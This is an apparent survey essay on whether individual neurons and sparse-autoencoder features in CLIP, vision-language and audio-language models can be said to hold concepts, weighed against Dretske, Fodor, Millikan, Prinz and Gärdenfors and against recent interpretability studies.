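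In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske instead argued that a state has the function of indicating F if learning made it a cause of some output because it indicates F. Two learning processes put the finance neuron to use. CLIP's training connected it to captions. The researchers then trained the linear probe, which left CLIP unchanged but presumably gave the neuron a large weight for "piggy bank", because ImageNet has many pictures of piggy banks and few of dollar signs. For the probe, the neuron then has the function of indicating piggy banks, and its response to the dog photograph is an error, though it may not be an error for CLIP. Edwards similarly argued that a pattern of activity in brain cells represents something only for whatever receives it.

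Fodor's theory of concepts is the most natural one for anyone who hopes to find a concept in a single neuron. He was an atomist, meaning he held that what a concept is about does not depend on its connections to other concepts. On this view, a creature could in principle have the concept of a piggy bank without the concept of saving, and the associations around the finance neuron would not matter in themselves.

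Fodor answers the disjunction problem with asymmetric dependence, in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and *A Theory of Content* (1990). On this account, a state means X if Xs cause it as a matter of law and anything else that causes it does so only because Xs do. On a dark night, a horse may make someone think "cow", but only because cows make that person think "cow". If cows no longer caused the thought, horses wouldn't either, but cows would still cause it if horses didn't. The finance neuron would mean *piggy bank* if dollar signs activated it only because piggy banks do.

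This seems unlikely, since dollar signs appear with captions about money whether or not there are any piggy banks. One could test it by disabling the paths from objects to the neuron in the existing network and checking whether text still activates it, then disabling the paths from text and checking whether objects still do. This would be more direct than retraining CLIP without pictures of piggy banks, because Fodor meant a dependence between the causal links as they are now, whatever order they formed in.

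*Dyslexify* (2025) and *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* come close to the reverse test on other CLIP models. Both suppressed or altered the components that make CLIP sensitive to text, and in the second, object classification improved under typographic attack. So the response to objects probably does not depend on the response to text. If the response to text could also survive without the response to objects, then by Fodor's condition the neuron would mean neither *piggy bank* nor *dollar sign*, but either their disjunction or something on which both responses depend, most obviously money.

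Fodor also noticed that a concept can be active without anyone making a mistake. The word "bread" may make someone think of butter without making them believe there is butter on the table. The dollar signs might activate the concept of money in the same way. The neuron would then neither misrepresent the dog photograph nor represent it correctly, because a concept on its own is neither true nor false. Only the classification "this is a piggy bank" would be false. CLIP's own output is a matching score, which doesn't distinguish "here is a piggy bank" from "this has something to do with piggy banks". Fodor also required that concepts combine into structured thoughts, and researchers have tested vision-language models against this requirement.

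In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Millikan argues that what a state represents depends on the mechanisms that use it, which she calls its consumers. The state represents whatever had to be true for its consumers to do their job on the past occasions that explain why they still exist. Snapping at small dark things helped frogs only when the things were food, so the state that triggers the snap represents food.

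In CLIP's training, the consumer of the image vector was the comparison with captions, which succeeded when the right caption scored above the others in the batch. A high activation of the finance neuron helped when the right caption was about money, so the activation represents something like "the caption for this is about money". On the internet, a photograph of a dog covered in dollar signs probably came from an advertisement or a joke about vet's bills, and its caption would have mentioned money. If so, the neuron represents the dog photograph correctly, and the mistake comes from asking which object is in the picture, which CLIP's training did not reward identifying. Millikan's theory still allows the neuron to misrepresent. For example, a screenshot of computer code that contains "$$$" might activate it although the caption is about programming. OpenAI could settle the question by counting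 how many training images with dollar signs had captions about money.

It is debatable whether training can give a neuron a function in Millikan's sense. On her account, things normally get their functions from a history of copying, in which new items exist because earlier ones did something useful. But training adjusts a single network and need not copy anything. Justin Garson has argued for a looser condition, that some parts persist at the expense of others because of what they do, as synapses may in a developing brain. CLIP's connections could plausibly meet that condition.

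A more troubling objection comes from the biases that OpenAI's researchers found, including an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America. If captions on the English-language internet often paired the two, this response helped CLIP match captions to images. Millikan's theory would then seem to count Latin America as part of what the neuron correctly represents, although we would want to call the response a prejudice. Her defender could reply that the neuron represents what people write about, and does so accurately even where those people are prejudiced. But by the same reasoning, the finance neuron represents how people caption pictures, which is very different from the concept of a piggy bank. On all three theories, it is doubtful that the finance neuron gives CLIP that concept, at least without the probe.

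### Whether a written word in a picture is a second modality

CLIP's image encoder receives only pixels, so the written word "spider" is to it a visual pattern that often appears in the same pictures as spiders, as cobwebs do. Goh and colleagues put "reading" in quotation marks for this reason. They suggest that the match between the image encoder and CLIP's separate text encoder is closer to hearing a name, but they found this match less interesting because CLIP is trained directly to produce it. Typing the caption "a piggy bank" does not activate the finance neuron; it only determines how much weight the neuron gets.

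This affects whether we can infer a concept from the neuron. In the human case, the best argument for invariance was that a state shared by a face and a name lets a person use what they have heard about someone when they see them. The Spider-Man neuron connects one kind of image with another. This is weaker evidence that the network has a shared state for thinking about Spider-Man, because it could learn many such connections just by registering what tends to appear together in pictures.

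However, the encoder has learned more than a list of pairings, and more than cobwebs would suggest. It has evidently picked up some vocabulary from pixels, even though a written word looks nothing like what it stands for. The team fed it pictures of words and subtracted the average activation for words in general. Once they had also masked the neurons that respond to spelling, the result for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" matched "queen" in some cases. The closest words to "France" included "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis" and "Les", so spelling and which words appear together seem to play a part too. The team found no word in a non-Latin script that the encoder could connect with its meaning.

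When a model reads words from pixels rather than as typed text, its accuracy also depends on how the words look. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, made 300 images that each contain two overlapping texts, one in thin sharp outlines and one in soft shading. People read both completely in 96% of the images. Six recent commercial models read nearly all the outlined texts when the prompt explained the arrangement, but no more than 1% of the shaded ones. When the team shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines disappeared and the models read at least 93.7% of the shaded texts. So the models could read soft shading, but not under sharp outlines.

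The Spider-Man neuron is cross-modal only in a weak sense. Some human concept cells also respond to spoken names. The equivalent test for a network is whether the same unit becomes active for both a picture and typed or spoken words.

The written word "spider" is poor evidence that a spider is present but much better evidence that somebody is talking about spiders. The response of these neurons to text therefore fits the topic reading better than the object reading.

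### One content or several

A topic such as money could still be a single content, but some neurons in CLIP look more like bundles of several contents. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues called such neurons conjoined. They suggested that a conjoined neuron's meanings overlap superficially, for example in spelling, and then spread in different directions, though they had not ruled out coincidence.

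Nick Cammarata, who worked on the 2021 article and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, turned this suggestion into a general hypothesis, which he called recursive generalization, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). The hypothesis is that a neuron grows offshoots as it develops in training, as a branch does. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata argues that most apparent polysemanticity comes from this growth and that networks do not pack unrelated meanings together for lack of space.

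The hypothesis has changed how Cammarata reads older evidence. In 2021 he and his co-authors cited a neuron in Inception v1 that responds to cats and cars. They decided that it did not detect something the two have in common, because feature visualisation produced a whole cat's head, with whiskers, as well as the chrome and corners of a car. According to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026), he now thinks that the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. As with the frog, a common shape and a list of two things can both explain the same responses.

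A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate pole. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related ones, while another 7% have two related functions and 2–4% remain unexplained. He warns that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as a single thing, and asks readers to treat it as a rough guide.

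Other researchers were less impressed. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Nanda also complained that the claim stretches the word "readable". Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Both his estimate and the 90% estimate could be right, because someone could have a good label for every neuron without knowing how the neurons produce an answer together.

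Having one main job also doesn't give a neuron one content. "Do it yourself" is related to "diy" by meaning, and "diy" to "iy" by spelling, but "do it yourself" is not itself a case of "iy". A shared history links the three. The hypothesis may still help Dretske's and Millikan's theories of content, because both depend on history. Snapshots of CLIP from different stages of training could show whether the finance neuron responded first to dollar signs or to piggy banks, and how its response was useful at each stage.

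Two studies from November 2026 examined more closely what neurons do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) grouped each neuron's activations by which other neurons drive them and which use them. Most neurons had a single group, or one group that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

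In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) started from what a neuron contributes to a model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a neuron of this kind always adds the same vector to the model's running state, scaled by its activation. One neuron in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron might seem to mix computer security with the Bible. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

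Their approach resembles Millikan's because it is based on what a neuron provides to the rest of the system, whereas a label based on top-activating examples is closer to Dretske's idea of what a state indicates. Whether a neuron seems to have one meaning or several can depend on which approach is used. The finance neuron responds to both china pigs and punctuation, but its output does the same thing in both cases. However, looking at outputs makes a single meaning easier to find, because a neuron that adds one fixed vector will make a similar contribution however mixed its causes are. The two Johns are united by a word, so the neuron's single content is probably something like "the next word is John", which falls well short of a concept of either of them.

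At the end of November, inneratom-ai (2026) questioned another part of Goodfire's case in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Tigges and colleagues had found that one model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9% when they removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in its expert blocks, the parts it switches on selectively. inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The number also rose with size in the other three families of standard design, though only 1.4-fold in one of them.

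These counts measure how many neurons a model needs at once. A neuron could still have exactly one meaning while the model used hundreds of thousands of others to process the same word. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study of the 90% claim. A narrow task can require far fewer neurons. Arora and colleagues reproduced almost all of an 8-billion-parameter model's subject–verb agreement with about 200. Predicting ordinary text evidently takes many more, so even a neuron with one clear meaning would usually supply only a small part of what the model represents at that moment.

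## Vision-language models whose features mostly split by modality

No single neuron in CLIP can respond to both a photograph and a typed caption, because the image encoder and the text encoder are separate networks. But their output vectors share one space, so a sparse autoencoder could find features there that respond to both. Researchers at Harvard looked for such features in four models and found that nearly all the features responded to only photographs or only captions. Many of these features formed matching pairs, so perhaps a linked pair could function as a concept just as well as a single cross-modal unit could.

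### Features for photographs and features for captions

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on the outputs of CLIP and three later models, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. They used 600,000 output vectors for images and captions from COCO, a standard dataset of captioned photographs of everyday scenes. Each SAE learned 4,096 directions, kept only the strongest activations in each batch of inputs and set the rest to zero.

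The modality score measures which kind of input a feature responds to:

modality score of feature i = Iᵢ / (Iᵢ + Tᵢ)

Here Iᵢ is the feature's average activation over images and Tᵢ its average over texts. A score of 1 means that only images activate the feature, 0 means that only texts do, and ½ means that both do equally. The bridge score measures how strongly an image feature i and a text feature j are connected:

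bridge score of i and j = (average of zᵢ · wⱼ over matching pairs) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

where zᵢ is the activation of i on a photograph, wⱼ is the activation of j on its caption, and the cosine is 1 if the two features' directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Suppose there are four photographs with captions, and the first two show surfing. Feature i has activations of 0.8, 0.6, 0 and 0 on the photographs, which average 0.35, and its average on the captions is 0.02. Its modality score is 0.35/0.37, or about 0.95. Feature j has activations of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 on the captions and none on the photographs, so its score is 0. Multiplying feature i's activation on each photograph by feature j's on its caption gives the products zᵢ · wⱼ, which are 0.40, 0.30, 0 and 0 and average 0.175. If the cosine between the two features' directions is 0.6, the bridge score is 0.175 × 0.6, or 0.105.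 If the directions were perpendicular, the score would be zero, however often the two features were active together.

In all four models, the modality scores were concentrated at 0 and 1. A minority of features had scores near ½, but they were weak, and one-modality features accounted for almost all of the total activation. Many image features still had high bridge scores with text features on the same subject. For example, an image feature for surfboards was linked to a cluster of related descriptions.

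An image vector is approximately the sum of its zᵢdᵢ, and a caption vector the sum of its wⱼdⱼ. CLIP computes similarity as the dot product of these vectors, which is therefore approximately the sum of zᵢwⱼ(dᵢ·dⱼ) over all pairs of features. If the directions have length 1, the average of this sum over matching photographs and captions is the sum of all the bridge scores. So a bridge score is the contribution of one pair of features to the average similarity between photographs and their captions. It ignores mismatched captions, so two features that were active for nearly every photograph and every caption would have a high bridge score without helping CLIP to choose the right caption.

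An SAE starts from random numbers, so a second training run may find different features. The team trained five SAEs on SigLIP2's vectors and matched the directions between each pair of runs as closely as possible. The average similarity between matched directions was only 0.16, where 1 would mean identical. But about 512 of the 4,096 features accounted for 99% of the total activation, and the average similarity for the 512 most active features was 0.92. Features like "red" or "two women" appeared in every run, but one for yaks might not. The most active features also stayed much the same when the team varied the mix of images and texts from 5:1 to 1:5. The split is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one run, but it could still come from the method that all the runs shared.

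Papadimitriou and colleagues tested how far the features just follow the modality gap, the separation of image vectors from text vectors within the shared space, by using each direction on its own to classify vectors as image or text. Many of the most active directions did this very well, but a substantial number did hardly better than chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2. Because of the SAE's cut-off, a feature can be active only for photographs even if its direction hardly distinguishes them from captions. If photographs of surfboards typically score 0.31 on a direction, captions about surfboards score 0.29, and the cut-off is 0.30, the feature will be active for the photographs but not for the captions.

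### Whether the split belongs to the model or to the tool

If the cut-off can produce one-modality features, a different kind of SAE might find shared ones. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) used an SAE based on matching pursuit, which picks the direction that best fits a vector, subtracts its contribution and repeats on what is left. For a photograph of a zebra and the caption "a zebra in the savannah", the first features picked may differ by modality, while later picks may include the same zebra feature. On the same four models, this method found more features that respond to both images and text.

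In *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) changed the training objective instead. For each feature they added a penalty of √(z² + w²), where z is the feature's activation on a photograph and w is its activation on the caption. The total penalty is 2 if the photograph and caption activate different features at strength 1, but about 1.41 if they both activate the same feature at that strength. With this penalty and some random masking, many more of the features responded to both modalities. Accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs from feature activations alone rose from 30.3% to 37.3%, although CLIP's full vectors reach 68.6%.

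They also proved that whenever a split set of directions fits well-aligned pairs, there is another set in which every photograph shares active features with its caption. This doesn't show that the model already had the shared concepts, because the new set may need as many extra directions as there are pairs. A direction used for only one photograph and its caption would be more a label for that pair than a concept.

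In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for shared features. They assumed that a shared feature should be equally strong, on average, in images and texts, and gave their SAE a small reward for activating the same features for an image and its paired text. In six models, most of the resulting features were shared. A few very active features responded to only one modality, as did others that registered things like bad cropping.

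The team then removed all the one-modality features, which nearly closed the modality gap. Recall in retrieving the right photographs from captions fell by about 0.02 at most in five of the six models, but by 0.125 in the smaller of two CLIP models. One can see why removal might be harmless by writing an image vector as a + m and a text vector as b + n, where a and b are the shared parts and m and n are the one-modality parts. Their dot product is a·b + a·n + m·b + m·n. If m and n are perpendicular to the shared parts and to each other, only a·b is left, so removing them changes no ranking.

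A test on artificial data showed that an ordinary SAE can produce a split that isn't in the data. When every shared concept had exactly the same direction in both modalities, the ordinary SAE scored 0.29 for matching the true pattern of activations, and the modified one scored 0.52. When the directions differed, both scored about 0.82, so the reward did not seem to create false shared features.

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, think that in real models the image and text directions for a concept differ. They trained one SAE on image vectors and another on text vectors, then looked for features that were active for matching photographs and captions. One such pair, for baseball, had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine between its directions was 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees. Even among pairs with correlations of 0.8 or more, the directions typically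 differed. When two directions have cosine ρ, replacing them with their average loses a share (1 − ρ)/2 of each one's squared length, or 21% for baseball. An SAE with enough capacity will therefore keep them separate, and a penalty that merges them makes its reconstructions worse.

They instead kept the two SAEs and matched their features afterwards. This method ranked the right caption first for 16.0% of photographs, compared with 7.1% for the method of Kaushik and colleagues. This shows that separate features can be useful, but the angles are weaker evidence, because two SAEs trained on the same images would also disagree to some extent. The angle between matched features in two image-only SAEs would be a good baseline.

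The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to. The photograph direction for baseball can be rewritten as 0.76 times a shared direction plus 0.65 times a direction that only photographs use, and the caption direction as 0.76 times the same shared direction plus 0.65 times one that only captions use. If the three new directions are perpendicular, the cosine between the original two is 0.76 × 0.76, or 0.58, as before. The original description needs one active feature per input and the shared-feature description needs two, so an SAE that has to keep few features active will favour the original. The angle is a fact about the model, but whether the model contains two baseball features or a shared feature plus one specific to each modality is partly a matter of description. The removal experiment favours the shared-feature description as an account of what the models use to match photographs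 with captions.

In models that write text about images, the number of shared features depends heavily on the criterion for counting a feature as shared. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, examined 5,000 SAE features from LLaVA-NeXT. Another model described what the five images that most activated each feature had in common, and did the same for the five texts that most activated it. It produced both descriptions for 249 features. Of these, 223 counted as multimodal when the two descriptions had to have a similarity of at least 0.7, 132 at 0.8, and 23 at 0.9.

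A method without SAEs also found mostly separate groups. *Through the LENS* (Kachko, Lapid and colleagues, 2026) divided a model's activations into 8,192 neighbourhoods and called a neighbourhood mixed if neither images nor text made up 80% of it. In LLaVA-1.5, the number of mixed neighbourhoods rose from 0 at layer 8 to 472 at layer 29. In Qwen3-VL, which feeds image information into several early layers, the number fell from 464 at layer 9 to 61 at layer 18, then rose to 128. Grouping activations by position separates the modalities wherever there is a gap between them, even if they share directions, so these numbers probably understate how much is shared. But the differences between layers and models must come from the models, because the same method was used throughout.

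The choice of sparse autoencoder can affect how often a feature's image and text descriptions agree. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) encouraged features in Qwen2.5-VL to cover whole regions of an image, such as a bench without the grass around it. Although this change applied only to images, the proportion of features whose image and text descriptions agreed rose by 4.3% at one layer.

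### Concepts as linked perceptual records

Linked pairs are roughly what concept empiricists expect, though they will disappoint someone who expects a concept to be a single symbol. In *Perceptual Symbol Systems* (1999), the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argued that the brain stores records of perceptual states and thinks by partly re-enacting them. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, in *Furnishing the Mind* (2002), holds that a concept is a perceptual record, or a network of linked records, that the thinker can call up to stand in for a category. A surfer's concept of a surfboard might include its shape, the feel of wax and the sound of the word. Neither theory needs amodal symbols, which are symbols in a code not tied to any particular sense.

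Some behavioural evidence supports them. In a 2003 experiment by Diane Pecher, René Zeelenberg and Barsalou, people were quicker to confirm that a blender is loud after a question about another sound than after one about a taste. This would be expected if answering involves imagining the sound, but an amodal system that groups facts about sounds together could produce the same delay.

On Prinz's theory, an image feature for surfboards with strong links to caption features is a better candidate for a concept than a single amodal surfboard unit would be. The links are real in that they contribute to CLIP's similarity scores. But CLIP fits the theory only loosely. Prinz thinks each sense has its own code, whereas CLIP's image and text features are directions in one shared space, and some are nearly neutral between the modalities. So even a feature that only photographs activate need not be in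 a visual code.

The other difficulty is that CLIP re-enacts nothing. On Barsalou's account, hearing the word "surfboard" reactivates a visual record. CLIP's text encoder cannot activate its image encoder; the system only compares the vectors they produce. Models that process images and text in the same layers come closer to re-enactment. Kachko and colleagues changed what these models wrote by moving activations towards the centre of a neighbourhood, both within one modality and across modalities. This shows that a record in one modality can affect processing in another, but not that this happens without intervention when the model reads a word.

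Heemskerk and Piccinini propose a middle position in *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*. They suggest that concepts may be hubs that link the resources for simulating sights and sounds to representations of words, which people can recombine fairly freely. Going from a simulation to words compresses the information and loses some of it, and going back fills in detail. The shared part of the baseball pair resembles such a hub because it keeps only what the photographs and captions have in common. If concepts are hubs, the shared part is the better candidate for the concept after all, and the one-modality features are the records it connects.

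The oldest objection to empiricism is that no perceptual record seems able to stand for an abstract concept such as *democracy* or *truth*. Barsalou replied that people can also store records of inner states and of whole situations. Someone might grasp truth by imagining a situation, comparing it with what they perceive and registering that the two match. Prinz points to scenes, emotions and words, which people also see and hear. A person's concept of democracy might link pictures of polling stations to many remembered sentences.

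The appeal to words may be too permissive. If remembered sentences are enough for *democracy*, a language model trained only on text could have that concept, and perception in the ordinary sense would play little part in the account. Empiricists could insist that the words must eventually connect to something non-verbal. The SAE results can't show whether vision-language models meet this requirement in the case of abstract concepts, because the captions in COCO mostly describe visible things.

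A second objection concerns composition, or how simple concepts combine into complex ones. Fodor and Ernest Lepore's example, from the 1990s, is the pet fish. A goldfish is a typical pet fish but neither a typical pet nor a typical fish, so combining records of a typical pet and a typical fish won't produce a typical pet fish. Yet anyone who has the concepts *pet* and *fish* can understand "pet fish". Prinz answers that people can combine concepts by rule when they must but often draw on memory instead. Someone who has seen goldfish in bowls will recall them, and someone who hasn't will imagine something duller. This is plausible as psychology, but the rule still needs something to combine, and typical examples seem unsuitable.

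Dhimoïla and colleagues provide some evidence about how combination works in these models. They took the vector for a photograph of a ruby, added the vector for a text like "is not red but blue" and looked for the nearest photograph, which should show a sapphire. Adding the whole text vector produced results outside the range of real image vectors. Adding only the shared features kept the results much closer to that range without making retrieval worse. So the one-modality features, which most resemble perceptual records, hindered combination. This is a mild point against the empiricist, whose account requires perceptual records themselves to combine.

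### Concepts as regions in a similarity space

On the similarity-space view, a concept is a region of a space, so looking for it in a feature or a pair of features was a mistake. Peter Gärdenfors, in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), holds that the region is usually convex, meaning that anything between two lighthouses in the space is also a lighthouse. One way to get such regions is to place a typical example of each category in the space and assign every other item to the nearest example. Concepts depend on where things lie relative to one another, so rotating the whole space would leave the concepts unchanged even though every feature would point in a new direction.

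The modality gap is a problem for a simple version of this view. In CLIP's space, a caption about baseball can be closer to a caption about tennis than to a photograph of a baseball game. Convex regions drawn there would separate captions from photographs before they separated baseball from tennis. Gärdenfors allows some dimensions to count for more than others, so he could ignore those that distinguish the modalities, as Dhimoïla and colleagues in effect did when they removed the one-modality features. Anyone who does this still has to justify the choice of dimensions, preferably by showing that the model relies on the ones they keep.

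The best-known evidence of human-like similarities in these models comes from Du and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. A language model and a vision-language model, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision, had to pick the odd one out of three objects. With 1,854 objects there are about 1.06 billion possible triplets, and the team collected 4.7 million judgements. They then gave each object a list of 66 numbers, none of them negative, chosen to predict the judgements. The probability that objects i and j count as the most alike of i, j and k is

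e^(xᵢ·xⱼ) / (e^(xᵢ·xⱼ) + e^(xᵢ·xₖ) + e^(xⱼ·xₖ))

where each x is one object's list. If the three dot products are 2, 1 and 0, the first pair wins about 67% of the time.

The 66 dimensions were mostly easy to interpret, and objects clustered by kind much as they do when people do the task. The dimensions also corresponded well to activity in human brain areas that respond to bodies, places and faces. This is good evidence that the models judged similarity roughly as people do. It is weaker evidence about how the models represent objects, because the dimensions summarise their choices and nobody found them inside the networks. A model that had learned what people write about objects might make similar choices with a quite different internal geometry.

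### Whether separately trained models arrive at the same similarities

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) makes the stronger claim that capable networks come to share an internal geometry even when they are trained on different kinds of data. It argues that pictures and sentences both reflect the same world, so models that get better at predicting either should converge on a common statistical model of that world. If this is right, then on the similarity-space view, a network trained only on text and one trained only on images might end up with much the same concept of a lighthouse.

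Their main test used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they used a vision model to find the ten nearest other images, and a language model to find the ten other captions nearest to its caption. The score was the average share of neighbours that the two lists had in common. Better language models generally scored higher, but the absolute agreement was modest. One typical pair of models scored 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten, though chance would give only about 0.01.

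The critics first asked when such agreement arises. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) notes that Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found in 2025 that it varies with how similar the modalities are and how much information they share. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) then showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some measures of agreement rise with model size even for unrelated data. Wider layers produce more similarity by chance, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers to search for the best match. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones.

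After this correction, the correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares all similarities at once, but stayed at about 0.85 for shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them, and named this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

Koepke and colleagues doubt that vision and language models agree in detail even on which samples are nearest neighbours. The agreement score for the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when they searched 15 million samples instead of 1,024. In a small collection, the only other car may be a car's nearest neighbour in both models. In a large one, the nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose in the vision model and a caption about the same make in the language model. Agreement was stable when the number of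 neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, so the models seem to share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

Two papers from autumn 2026 re-examined overall structure. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) compared models on which items are connected and, separately, on how far apart the items are. To measure overall structure, they used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the items. More capable models agreed more on both these links and neighbours, but the trend flattened when the distances also had to match.

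Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the shared links in such trees join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree adds little to the older measure. They also found that the correction for picking the best pair of layers can remove a real trend. When they fixed the layers, the trend in overall similarity remained. They conclude that the studies applied tests of different strength, and that convergence of the overall geometry is still an open question.

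On the similarity-space view, agreement on broad categories might be enough for a shared concept of a car, but probably not for a shared concept of a particular make. Gärdenfors also treats concepts as convex regions, which depend on which points lie between which others, and a list of nearest neighbours does not determine that. The firmest results so far therefore concern less structure than his theory uses.

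### Whether similar concepts are the same concept

Fodor and Lepore raised a more basic objection in *Holism* (1992) and in later exchanges with the philosopher Paul Churchland, who located concepts in the geometry of neural activity. No two thinkers have exactly the same geometry, so on this theory their concepts can only be similar. But to compare the positions of two people's concepts, we must first match the dimensions of one space to those of the other. If both spaces have a dimension for hardness, then both people represent hardness, which is exactly the same content. The theory therefore relies on sameness of content without explaining it.

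Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell replied in 2000 that one can measure the distances between items within each network and check whether the two sets of distances correlate. The method does not require the networks' dimensions to match, and Churchland adopted it. The tests of the Platonic hypothesis work on the same principle.

The reply removes the need to match dimensions, but someone must still match the items. In those tests, the researchers pair each photograph with its caption, and Gröger and colleagues relied on the fact that shuffling the pairs destroys the agreement. Two spaces could also have the same shape but concern different things, as a map of one island might happen to fit another. Presumably, a point concerns lighthouses because lighthouses, or words about them, cause the network to occupy it. A defender of similarity spaces can accept this, but the resulting theory is partly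 causal and has the same difficulties about Aniston-or-Kudrow and piggy-banks-or-dollar-signs.

Similarity also comes in degrees, while people usually say that someone has a concept or doesn't. A cut-off for having a concept would be as arbitrary as the choice between thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9, which changed the number of multimodal features from 223 to 23. One could reply that human concepts vary too, and people still understand each other well enough.

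But suppose a model whose region for lighthouses is merely similar to ours classifies a floodlit church tower as a lighthouse. We can't tell from the region alone whether the model has made a mistake or has a slightly broader concept. With people, we usually settle this by looking at how the community uses the word. We could apply the same standard to a model that learned from the community's captions, but it lies outside the model's similarity space.

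## Neurons shared by sound and text in audio-language models

An audio-language model answers written questions about recordings. Unlike CLIP, it sends both kinds of input through the same layers. Developers usually build one by attaching an audio encoder to a language model trained on text alone. Some neurons in such models respond both to an angry voice and to the sentence "The speaker feels angry". If a neuron like this responded to sentences about anger before the model received any sound, did the network already have the concept of anger?

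### Earlier evidence from pictures and other languages

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, studied a similar case with pictures. Their system joined GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, to BEIT, an image encoder trained without any text. The only connection was a single layer of weights, trained on captioned images. GPT-J was frozen, so this training did not change its weights.

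The team compared this system to a case that William Molyneux described to John Locke in 1688. Molyneux asked whether a blind person who gained sight would immediately recognise by eye the objects they knew by touch. A 2011 study found that people who had just had sight-restoring surgery could not do this, but learned to within days.

The joined system wrote competent captions. The translation from pictures into words must have happened inside GPT-J rather than in the connecting layer, because the words nearest to that layer's output fitted the pictures no better than the words nearest to random vectors did. One neuron in GPT-J's layer 14, for example, was active for the parts of pictures that showed horses, and it raised the probability of words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies".

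When the team removed the 6,400 neurons that contributed most to a noun in the caption, the probability of that noun fell by 80% on average. Removing the same number of random neurons from the same layers had little effect. Some of the drop was to be expected, because the team had picked the neurons by their estimated effect on that noun. GPT-J was frozen, so text alone had shaped the horse neuron.

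Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, proposed that this kind of sharing is general, and that a model's middle layers represent inputs with the same meaning similarly, whatever their form. The name comes from a theory that one brain region combines information from separate sensory areas. They found this similarity for translations, computer code, arithmetic, images and sounds. Even "5+3" and "two plus six" produced more similar activations than expressions with different values did.

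Wu and colleagues also took the last step of a model, which turns activations into words, and applied it to the middle layers. When Llama 3 processed Chinese text, the activations in most of the later layers were closer to the English word for what came next than to the Chinese word. Using English words to change activations also had predictable effects on how the model handled other kinds of input. For sound, however, this evidence came from one model and did not include speech.

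### How to find a shared neuron

*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) looks for individual neurons shared by sound and text in three models: Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio. It covers four attributes of a recording: the speaker's emotion (5 labels), the speaker's gender (2), the language spoken (8) and the animal making a sound (9).

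Take the label "angry". The model receives recordings of angry voices, each followed by a question about the speaker's tone. In separate runs it receives five sentences such as "The speaker feels angry" and "This is an angry voice". For each kind of input, every neuron gets a distinctiveness score:

score for "angry" = average activation for "angry" − average activation for the other four emotions

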